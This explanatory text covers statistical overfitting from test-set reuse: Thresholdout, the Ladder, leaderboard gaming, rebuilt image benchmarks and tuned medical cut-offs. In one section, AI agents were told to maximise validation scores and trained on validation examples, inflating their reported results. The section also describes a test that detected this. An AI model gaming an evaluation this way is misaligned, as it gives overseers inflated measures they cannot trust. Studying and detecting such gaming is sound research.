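The researchers then ran the same analysis through Thresholdout with a tolerance of 0.04. A feature's two correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so the program mostly returned the training value, and the analyst's choice used very little information from the holdout. The final classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout, and the program's estimate of its accuracy was valid. In another run, 20 of the features were weakly but genuinely related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

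Flexible models often fit their training data almost perfectly. The gap between training and test accuracy then exceeds the tolerance for nearly every version, and the budget soon runs out. But the proof doesn't require the comparison value to come from the training set, so a team could use validation accuracy instead.

### The Ladder

Thresholdout tries to give an accurate answer about every version. In a competition, the organiser mainly needs to know how good the best one is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this easier task. It has one setting, a step size η:

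1. Score the new version on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than η, round the new score to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

If the step is 1 point and the best score so far is 88%, a developer whose new version scores 88.7% still sees 88%. They can't tell whether the change helped a little or made things much worse, so they can't identify and accumulate the small lucky gains that the voting attack on coin flips depended on.

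The proof counts what the developer could have seen. Released scores can rise only about 1/η times. The whole history of feedback is therefore a short list of the rounds in which the score rose and the values it rose to. Applying the union bound to all such lists shows that, after k versions, the released score is within ε + η of the best version's true accuracy, except with probability at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4k/η) + 1 ).

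With the best choice of η, the error is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Even with adaptivity, k again appears only inside a logarithm, so the amount of data needed grows slowly with k. But because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed with a square root.

With 1,000 test prompts and 100 versions, the formula gives the Ladder a margin of about 33 points at 95% confidence. That is too wide to be useful in practice, though the same kind of counting gives 59 points if the developer sees exact scores. The Ladder's margin also grows more slowly as the number of versions increases. With 10,000 versions, it is about 38 points, while the margin for exact scores is well over 100.

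Blum and Hardt also offer a variant without a fixed step size. It compares the new version with the current best item by item, and requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 80 of 1,000 prompts, the new one needs at least 9 more correct answers than the current best. This corresponds to a fairly lenient significance test, at a level of about 0.15, and Blum and Hardt call their use of it primarily heuristic.

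They first tested this version with the coin-flip attack on 4,000 labels, adapting the attacker's strategy to the Ladder by letting only record-setting submissions vote. The reported score was still within the range expected from the best of k random guesses. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker gets only about log k of them. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to Kaggle's photo-quality contest, and the ranking barely changed. The competitors would have lost little under the Ladder, although this contest had shown little overfitting anyway.

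### Limiting what reaches the developer

Both programs limit how much information about the test set reaches the developer. The simplest way to measure that information is to count the models the feedback could lead to, as in the analysis of the voting attack. The count can be much smaller than in that attack if most answers are the same. Suppose the company says only "not yet" until a version clears the pass bar, then stops testing. The answers before that point are identical, so the team's hundred attempts are the same hundred versions whatever the test set contains. Testing them takes no more data than if the team had fixed them all in advance.

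Hubis and colleagues use the same counting for a "meter" with five levels, which shows roughly how far the validation score is from the test score. A version that shows only the worst level reached needs fewer test examples, because that level can never go down, which leaves far fewer possible histories of readings. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a one-bit form of the Ladder with AI research agents.

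Thresholdout protects the test set by making every answer insensitive to any single item. Counting the possible answers doesn't explain this protection, because the noisy answers can be long numbers. Dwork and colleagues show that neither approach is a special case of the other, but that a developer can combine them and keep a guarantee.

The table shows how many test items the proofs require for 100 versions, an error of at most 1 point and 95% confidence.

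| Arrangement | What the developer learns | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Versions fixed in advance | All scores, at the end | 41,500 |
| "Not yet" until the first pass | When a version passes | 41,500 |
| Meter of Hubis and colleagues, worst level so far | The largest gap so far, in five levels | 110,000 |
| Meter of Hubis and colleagues, current level | Each version's gap, in five levels | 820,000 |
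| New test set each round | All scores, as they come | 4.1 million |
| Ladder | The best score so far | 40 million |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | All scores, until ten have used up the budget | 1.4 billion |

By these formulas, the two best-known mechanisms, the Ladder and Thresholdout, need more data than drawing a new test set every round until the number of versions reaches about 900 for the Ladder and about 30,000 for Thresholdout. These thresholds are high partly because the proofs have to cover the worst possible developer, and partly because the researchers didn't try to make the constants small. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their experiment.

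Both mechanisms may work well with much less data than their proofs require. In the simulations, 4,000 labels were enough for the Ladder and 10,000 cases were enough for Thresholdout. But the proofs don't cover a test set of 1,000 prompts, so a team that uses either mechanism with that few is relying on the simulations.

### Information from outside the mechanism

All these guarantees assume that the developer learns about the test set only through the mechanism. Hubis and colleagues encrypt the test set so that only its labellers can read it, and they assume that the labellers don't discuss it with developers. If a labeller tells a developer that the filter keeps missing requests written in slang, the guarantee no longer holds. Limits on scores don't protect against contamination either, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule it out for their language-model agents.

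If a competition's organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, a participant can open several accounts and combine the feedback from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard, a method that doesn't depend on who submitted what.

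Even an honest leaderboard may reveal too much if it ranks models in many ways. The Ladder works because new records are rare, but a filter that isn't the most accurate overall may still set a record for catching harmful requests, or for some weighting of catches against false alarms. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that when users can choose any weighting, the test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With only on the order of log k criteria, tracking the best score is as hard as answering k arbitrary adaptive questions.

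They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a random rule for sending each prompt to one of two existing models. For each prompt, the final entry used the model chosen by most of the rules that had looked good. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final entry falsely ranked first in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure was 95.2% when the leaderboard instead showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The final entry never ranked first on held-out data.

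On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut false winners from 56% to 8.4% with a single overall score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. A larger required improvement can also hide real progress. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

### When the holdout is tiny

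No rule for releasing scores can help if even the first score is mostly noise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score from a single use of a test set has a margin of error of 31 points at 95% confidence with 19 cases, and 48 points with eight.

The self-improving system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* otherwise follows much of the advice above. A coordinating agent splits each suite of test cases into training and held-out cases once, at the start. The agents that diagnose failures and draft new prompts see only the training cases. After each round, the coordinator takes only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. In the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases, one optimisation pass raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the held-out pass rate by 10.5.

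The paper argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and says that only here would it defend a claim that the improvement generalises. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. If only two results changed, and each was as likely to get worse as to get better, there is a one in four chance that both would improve. If other results changed and cancelled out, the evidence is weaker still. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, so the gain on those 19 cases may well be real, but it is little evidence of how large the gain would be on new cases.

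According to the paper, the system's other holdouts, which have four to eight cases, could show little beyond gross failure. Eight cases would probably reveal a drop in pass rate from 90% to 30%, but usually not one from 90% to 80%. For suites with fewer than twenty cases, the system has no holdout and relies on mechanical checks and an AI grader's opinion of whether each change will generalise.

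## How much overfitting to test sets has been measured?

Where researchers have measured it, ordinary development inflates test scores much less than it could in the worst case. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 30 versions of a model and used the same data to pick the best one and report its score. This raised the score by about 0.1 points on a test set of 11,000 images and about 2 points on one of 500 sentence pairs. The risk is greater when developers can read the test items or when a leaderboard hides most of their attempts.

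### History: rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018–2019

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. By 2018, researchers had been tuning models on the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, so any serious overfitting from test reuse should have shown up there.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of about 2,000 images. They drew the images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from and matched the original mix of search keywords. One researcher took the role of the original student labellers, and another checked the selection. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. Standard networks that had scored about 93% on the original test set scored about 85% on the new one.

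In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress.

It's tempting to blame the drop on years of test reuse, but Recht and colleagues point out that it has three possible components:

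drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test score overstates accuracy on the population the old test set was drawn from. The distribution gap is the difference in accuracy between that population and the one the new test set was drawn from. Sampling error is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop.

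A single model's drop doesn't show how much comes from each of the other two components, but comparing models developed over many years provides some evidence. Later models had more opportunity to fit the old test images, because their designers built on years of earlier scores. Yet progress looks larger on the new images, when it should look smaller if such fitting were the main cause of the drops. On CIFAR-10, an older network fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from 4.9 points to 10.3. Across all models, one extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the order of the models hardly changed.

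A harder test set would produce this pattern without any overfitting. To illustrate, Recht and colleagues give each model a skill and each image a difficulty, with difficulty normally distributed. If the new images are harder by a constant amount and vary as much as the old ones, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c,

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The older CIFAR-10 network gives c = 0.47. With that value, the formula predicts 95.3% for the best model, almost exactly the measured 95.5%, which leaves no sign that the best model had fitted the old images more closely than the older one.

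The fit is less exact on ImageNet. Setting c from AlexNet, an early neural network, predicts 73.7% for the model with the best original score, but that model got 72.2%. Later models may have overfitted a little more, or the new images may vary more in difficulty.

Recht and colleagues also showed how strongly accuracy depends on the choice of images. They asked crowd workers whether each candidate photograph matched its label, and used the answers to build three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. On the set that best matched the original test set's level of worker agreement, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points higher on the most widely accepted images.

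But worker agreement doesn't fully explain the drop. The best-matched set had an average acceptance rate of 73%, compared with 71% for the original images, so by this measure it should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues still consider a distribution gap the leading explanation, but they didn't identify which property made the new images harder.

They also cannot rule out that test reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since this would leave the ranking unchanged. To check that, researchers would need a second test set that was split off at random when the benchmark was created and kept hidden since.

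Kaggle competitions come closer to this design, because the organiser scores submissions on public test data during the contest and on separate data at the end. If the organiser splits one pool of data at random, a difference between the two scores can't be due to a distribution gap. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

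### Tuning on validation data and on test data

These studies looked for overfitting after the fact. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert set out to produce it under controlled conditions. They chose eight model architectures for each of five benchmarks, and repeated this procedure 30 times for each architecture:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from one pool, with equally large validation and test sets.
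2. Pick 30 configurations at random and train a model with each.
3. Choose the model with the best validation score and, separately, the one with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two chosen models.

That took 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in all. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial task based on handwritten digits) and three language tasks. In RTE the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

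The difference in step 4 directly measures selection bias. The validation-tuned model was chosen without the test set, so its test score is a fair estimate of how it performs on new data. The test-tuned model performs equally well on new data on average, because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool. Any average lead it has on the test set therefore comes from having been chosen on that set.

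| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average gap, in points | Range across architectures | Expected gap if all 30 versions were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.84 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.75 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.69 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.23 |

The last column shows the results of the best-of-k calculation for independent errors, using each benchmark's average accuracy. The measured gaps are between a quarter and a half of those values. There was no gap in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 13% of the MRPC runs, nearly always because the same model came first on both sets.

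The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the test set that Recht and colleagues had rebuilt. Models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%. Tuning on the test set had raised the reported accuracy without leading to the choice of noticeably better or worse models.

The top architecture was the same under both methods on every benchmark, and the full ranking was the same on three. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair each changed places, but the difference between the two architectures was far smaller than the variation from run to run.

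But this holds only if everyone tunes in the same way. When the models DeBERTa and RoBERTa were tuned on the validation set, DeBERTa came first on MRPC with 86.2% and RoBERTa came second with 86.0%. Tuning on the test set raised RoBERTa's score to 87.1%, which would have put it first if its developers alone had tuned that way.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* describes the effect as small relative to other sources of noise. The average gap was about half the run-to-run standard deviation on the image benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 times the standard deviation on the language tasks. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because noise averages out over repeated runs, whereas selection bias always pushes the score up. The effect was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but this shows only that the two methods sometimes chose different models,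 since the test-tuned model has the highest test score by definition and the gap can't be negative.

### The case for open test tuning

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should openly report tuning on test data and that the field should treat such tuning as normal, partly because it is already common. The organisers of GLUE, the collection that includes the three language tasks, withhold the official test labels, so researchers often tune and report on the same development data. The developers of BERT, an influential language model, restarted training several times on the smaller tasks and kept the run that did best on the development data. Calling the practice fraud gives people a reason to hide it, and hidden differences in tuning distort comparisons.

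Disclosure would help with rankings. It would help less in judging whether a model meets a passing threshold, because the reported score would still be too high. A reader who knows the search budget and the size of the test set can at least estimate how much too high it is.

The experiment also covers only a mild form of test reuse. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next trial, whereas a person or a more sophisticated optimiser does. Each search had only 30 trials, although a rerun of one MNIST-1D architecture with 100 trials and larger data sets gave a similar result, with no gap in 16 of 30 runs. Each search also involved only one team. The measured gaps therefore leave out the selection that accumulates on a public benchmark, where many teams build on one another's published scores and journals and conferences favour the methods that did well.

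### AI agents with little information to pass on

Bertran and colleagues studied a search in which earlier scores can guide later changes. They had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agent repeatedly edited the training code, trained a model and received its validation score. The researchers kept a separate holdout set that the agent never saw. Over runs of up to several hundred rounds, the validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks.

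To find out why, they tested how much information from the validation set the agent's final strategy contained. A second agent read the records of the search and compressed the strategy into a very short prompt. A third agent tried to reproduce the result using only this prompt and the training data. If it succeeds, whatever the first agent learned from hundreds of validation scores must fit in that prompt.

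The researchers repeated the test each of the 41 times the first agent set a new validation record. With prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the third agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 cases. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough to preserve performance, but eight were not. With a blank prompt, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent had at the start of its search, so the prompts contained useful information.

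A tolerance of 5% is wide, though. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, it amounts to 4.7 points, which is more than the inflation in any row of the table above. A successful reproduction is good evidence against large overfitting but can't rule out inflation of one or two points.

The mathematical guarantee for short prompts is weak too. A prompt of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of size V can take at most about V^(B+1) forms, so the union bound gives the reproduced model a margin of

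√( ((B + 1)·ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation cases, the bound is about 20 points at 95% confidence. It treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although nearly all would be nonsense. It also applies only to the reproduced model, not the one the first agent built.

### One bit of feedback

A second experiment gave a much tighter guarantee. The agent learned only whether its latest model had beaten the best so far, not the model's score. Bertran and colleagues capped each run in advance at 50 submissions and seven improvements.

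The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model that makes the j-th improvement then depends on the validation set only through the timing of the improvements up to that point. There are at most

N_j = C(49, j − 1)

possible timings, where C(49, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the 49 later submissions. Applying the union bound to these possibilities gives a margin of

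ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) ),

where δ_j is the share of the permitted failure probability that goes to the j-th improvement. With 5,000 validation cases and an overall confidence of 95%, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, which has about 14 million possible histories. If the agent had seen 50 exact scores, the same kind of counting would have given a margin of roughly 20 points.

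The margin can shrink further for accurate classifiers, because their errors vary less than Hoeffding's inequality assumes. For the last CIFAR-10 model, which scored 94%, a sharper inequality reduced the margin from 4.7 points to 2.5. Across the five classification tasks, the differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, well within the margins.

On all eight tasks, the agent with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as the agent that saw full scores, or slightly better. This suggests that the one-bit agent was mostly choosing between options whose effects were large enough to detect without an exact score.

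The guarantee holds only if the team sets both limits before the run and the validation set is reasonably large. With the harmful-request filter's 1,000 prompts, the simple formula gives a margin of 10.5 points for the seventh improvement.

### Overfitting on purpose

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agent overfit. They told it to maximise validation performance by any means and gave it direct access to the validation examples and their labels. For several tasks they shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels.

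At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had typically trained on the validation examples, either by mixing them into the training data or using them for a final round of training. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt couldn't reproduce the inflated results. Flagging every checkpoint where the fresh agent fell more than 5% short caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

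So the reproduction test works well against severe overfitting. But training on validation examples is contamination rather than selection by score, so the experiment gives little evidence of how far an agent under pressure could inflate its results if it saw only scores. Because the researchers changed both the instructions and the access, it also isn't clear how much the aggressive prompt contributed on its own.

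### Similar models and many classes

One reason so much test reuse does so little damage is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against an expected 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

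At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. By the formula for correlated versions, this reduces the expected excess of the best score by about a third. Mania and colleagues also examined models from an automated search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on 97.5% of images. The correlation between these models' errors is again about 0.6, because they were right about 97% of the time and would have agreed on most images even if their errors were independent.

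Similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why Fregonara and colleagues found only a quarter to a half of the expected inflation. Differences in quality probably explain much of the remaining shortfall. If one configuration is clearly better than the other 29, it will score highest on both the validation and the test set, and luck will have little influence on the choice.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models a test set can reliably evaluate. With 50,000 ImageNet images, the standard union bound covers about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with a margin of one point. Accounting for the observed similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. They prove that similarity can also help when developers respond to scores, but only if all the models the developers might have reached resemble a fairly small set of reference models, which is hard to check in practice.

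Feldman and colleagues also proved that overfitting a test set takes more queries when there are many classes. This may have helped to protect ImageNet, though less so once a good model has ruled out most of the labels. But a large number of classes can't explain the small gaps on MRPC, RTE and CoLA, which have only two, and it doesn't protect the harmful-request filter.

How researchers use scores may also protect against overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community unintentionally follows something like the Ladder, because people build on methods that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest. The one-bit experiment fits this explanation, since it shows that an agent can make good progress with such limited feedback. Feldman and colleagues add that the most effective attacks require some sophistication, so a developer is unlikely to carry one out by accident.

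### Private tests on a public leaderboard

These explanations are less reassuring when developers can make many attempts in private and publish only one score. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, with a 100-point lead corresponding to winning about 64% of votes.

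Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the operators let some companies test several unreleased models under false names and publish a score only for the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 such models before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

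The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure how much scores vary by chance. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from this noise. If 27 equally good variants had scores this noisy, the highest score would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

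The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Here some of the difference may be real, and picking the better version is a legitimate reason to test.

The size of the benefit of private testing is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage but about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, rejects the 100-point claim in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and says that the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from choosing a better model.

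The amount of bias in the public score depends on which votes count. If the score uses only votes cast after the company has chosen its model, luck in private testing doesn't inflate it, and the company keeps only the real benefit of having more candidates to choose from. If earlier votes also count, the score starts too high and stays that way until new votes outweigh them.

The operators said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, to stop companies from reporting just their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison replied that a company can still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the other results secret. The rule therefore rewards gaming and hides useful information about how reliably a company builds good models.

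Private testing also gives a company access to more of users' prompts. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the same leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Unlike picking a lucky score, training on this data makes the model better at the kind of prompt the leaderboard contains, but its rank becomes a weaker indicator of how well it would do elsewhere.

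LMArena also objected to the paper's figures on open models, saying that these models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

The researchers recommended that the operators publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the operators said they were reviewing some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models users see. They still disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives a company an advantage.

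### When to expect small effects

Test reuse usually does little harm when the test set is large, the versions differ clearly in quality and the developer sees only scores. The harmful-request filter has 1,000 test prompts and an accuracy of about 88%. If the team tried 30 equally good versions with independent errors, the best would score about 2.1 points too high. The experiments on test tuning found between a quarter and a half of the inflation calculated this way, which suggests about 0.5 to 1 point for the filter. A filter with a true accuracy of 89.3% could then easily appear to pass the 90% threshold.

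That estimate is more trustworthy early in a project than late. Early on, one version may be five points better than another, and the better one will score higher on almost any test set. Later changes may each be worth a tenth of a point or nothing. The versions are then nearly equal, so chance more often determines which one scores highest, and the inflation moves closer to the full 2.1 points. It can exceed 2.1 points if the team keeps every small change that raises the score.

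A language model's score can be unreliable even when the selection effect is small, because its training text may include the test questions. If a model does worse on a rebuilt test, the cause could be this contamination, test reuse or harder questions. Contamination also makes comparisons of models over time less informative, because newer models may have seen more copies of the old test.

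## Why does moving the threshold after seeing results undo the result?

In the searches described so far, developers chose among models, but a developer can also keep one model and change a threshold. Choosing the cut-off on the test data makes the reported accuracy too high. Changing the score required to pass after seeing the results doesn't affect the accuracy, but it makes a pass less meaningful, and sometimes meaningless.

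### The best cut-off for a useless score

Two rates describe a classifier at a given cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that score above the cut-off, such as the harmful prompts that the filter blocks. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that don't. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity. A common way to balance the two is to choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index,

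J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose output has nothing to do with the labels.

Suppose a developer tests a useless score on 50 positive and 50 negative cases. The true J is 0 at every cut-off. To find the measured J at each cut-off, we can go through the cases from highest score to lowest and keep a running total that starts at 0. Each positive case adds 1/50 and each negative case subtracts 1/50, and the total at any point is the J that the developer would measure with the cut-off there. The total also ends at 0, but it moves up and down at random in between, and a developer who picks the best cut-off reports its highest value.

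Since the score is useless, every order of positives and negatives is equally likely. With n cases in each class, a standard counting argument for random walks gives the chance that the highest point is at least k/n:

C(2n, n − k) / C(2n, n) ≈ exp(−k²/n).

For n = 50, the highest point averages about 0.12. By symmetry, the developer overstates sensitivity and specificity by about 6 points each.

Tuning the cut-off also raises the false-positive rate of a significance test. For a useless score, J measured at a cut-off fixed in advance near the middle of the scores has a standard error of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.164 only 5% of the time. At the best cut-off, J exceeds 0.164 about 26% of the time, by the same large-sample approximation. A developer who tunes the cut-off and then applies the ordinary test will therefore find a "significant" result for about one useless score in four.

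Choosing the cut-off on the test set overstates accuracy less when the score separates harmful from harmless prompts well, because most cut-offs are then clearly worse than the best one. Suppose the harmful-request filter is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group. If the truly best cut-off is right on 88% of prompts, the cut-off that does best on the test set will be right on about 88.55% of the test prompts on average. On new prompts it will be right about 87.8% of the time, because it is slightly off the true optimum. The test result therefore overstates accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 2 points for a useless score on the same number of prompts.

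In the earlier example, the team lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45, and the number of correct decisions rose from 880 to 901. Some of that gain is probably real, since there was no reason to expect 0.5 to be the best cut-off. But if 0.45 was the best cut-off on those prompts, a fair estimate of the filter's accuracy is about 89.4%, below the 90% needed to pass.

### "Optimal" cut-offs in cancer research

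Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because doctors want to use continuous measurements to divide patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) objected to a method that used the outcome data to choose the groups. Valid schemes, such as dividing patients at the median or into three equal groups, can be chosen before looking at the data.

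Many cancer researchers went on using a method that did. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, set out what was wrong with it. For a tumour marker, a substance or property that might predict survival, it works as follows:

1. Take each observed value of the marker as a cut-off, and divide the patients into those above and those below.
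2. Compare the survival of the two groups with a standard test, and note the P-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the marker were useless.
3. Call the cut-off with the lowest P-value "optimal", and report that P-value.

*Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) reports that choosing the "optimal" cutpoint after seeing the results makes about 40% of useless markers appear significant, instead of 5%. A reported P-value of 0.002 then corresponds to a true P-value of 0.05.

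The rate is higher than the 26% in the worked example because these researchers accept a difference in either direction, and because the P-value is calculated using each cut-off's own standard error, which gives lopsided divisions a better chance of being selected. Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues (2006), in *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes*, cite simulations in which the rate reached 50% with 50 cut-offs. Fifty independent tests would have given 92%, but neighbouring cut-offs give nearly the same result because moving a cut-off by one step reassigns only a few patients.

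Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated this with data from 109 breast-cancer patients from Freiburg. The marker was the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They shuffled its values at random among the patients, so that it could no longer predict anything, and then searched for the best cut-off. They did this a hundred times, and 44 of the searches gave a P-value below 0.05. None of the estimated effects was near zero, the true value.

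Altman looked quickly through a few issues of one cancer journal and found three papers that had used the method or probably had. One reported P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers in breast cancer, which became 0.29 and 0.06 after correction. The paper concluded that the second marker, again the S-phase fraction, was the strongest predictor, because it alone remained significant when analysed together with established risk factors. But its tuned cut-off gave it an advantage in that comparison. A developer makes the same mistake by tuning a new model's cut-off and then comparing the model with an older one at its default cut-off.

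A finding can remain significant after correction. For a blood marker in melanoma, the second paper reported a P-value below 0.001, and Altman's corrected value was still below 0.025. However, the marker lost its significance in the joint analysis with other factors.

Studies that each pick their own best cut-off are also hard to combine. Altman describes a review of 11 breast-cancer studies of the enzyme cathepsin D, which used cut-offs ranging from 24 to 78 units. The reviewers found remarkably large differences between the studies' results, and Altman thought cut-off searches probably explained some of the variation.

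### How far off is a tuned cut-off on real data?

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) uses real scores, whereas most research on this question has used simulated ones. The PHQ-9 gives each person a depression score, and doctors usually follow up on scores of 10 or more. The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom about 10% had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated this pool as the whole population, in which the cut-off with the highest Youden index was 8 (sensitivity 80.4%, specificity 82.0%).

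They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sample sizes. For each sample, they found the best cut-off and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the population.

| Participants per sample | Range of "best" cut-offs | Average excess in sensitivity, in points | Average excess in specificity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2–21 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5–11 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

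Sensitivity was 4.9 points too high with samples of 200 and 2.2 points too high with samples of 500. When Levis and colleagues instead used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average error was below 1 point at every sample size, so small samples alone didn't cause the bias.

The two columns of excess add up to the excess in J, which is 7.0 points for samples of 100. This understates how misleading a typical study would be, because it compares the sample result with the best J achievable in the population, and the cut-off chosen in a small sample usually performs worse than that. A doctor who adopted that cut-off would lose both the excess and the difference in J between it and the best cut-off.

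Sensitivity was distorted more than specificity because only about 10 people in a sample of 100 were depressed. A large test set can therefore give false reassurance. If the filter team had 1,000 prompts but only 50 were harmful, a cut-off tuned to catch more harmful prompts would depend on those 50.

Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a "best" cut-off that differed from the standard one. Of those studies, 40% recommended their own cut-off for the kind of patients they had studied. But in the resampling experiment, best cut-offs between 2 and 21 came from a single population, so much of the apparent difference between groups of patients may be chance.

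Selective reporting can bias results even when nobody recommends a new cut-off. If researchers report a cut-off only when it did well in their sample, its published figures come from lucky samples. Levis and colleagues note that this makes sensitivity look too low for cut-offs below the standard one and too high for those above it.

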